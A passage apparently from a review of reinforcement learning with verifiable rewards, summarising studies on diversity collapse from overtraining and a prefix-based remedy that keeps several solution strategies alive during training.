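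Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that further training on questions a model has already mastered can cause such losses, because it concentrates probability on the model's most likely responses without helping it solve more problems. Their method shifts training toward questions that can still expand the range of problems the model solves, and it improved average pass@k over a wide range of k. They add that a fall in pass@k at large k doesn't rule out new reasoning, because a model can gain some solutions while losing others.

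Huang and colleagues report a more severe outcome, in which accuracy itself collapsed late in training with five training recipes in both the Qwen and Phi model families. Different strategies also became increasingly hard to elicit by prompting, which suggests that training had removed more than redundant alternatives. They argue that good accuracy requires a minimum number of usable strategies and that training eventually leaves too few. In principle, though, a model with one reliable strategy for each question would always be right, so relying on fewer strategies need not by itself lower accuracy.

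Their remedy is also a kind of seed format. Before training, a second model writes several short prefixes for each question, each of which names a different method but includes no calculations. Each prefix gets its own group of rollouts, and an added term in the training objective keeps any one strategy from growing much faster than the others. At test time, the model receives no prefix and proposes a method itself. This improved scores by up to 13.4 points for Qwen and 11.5 for Phi.
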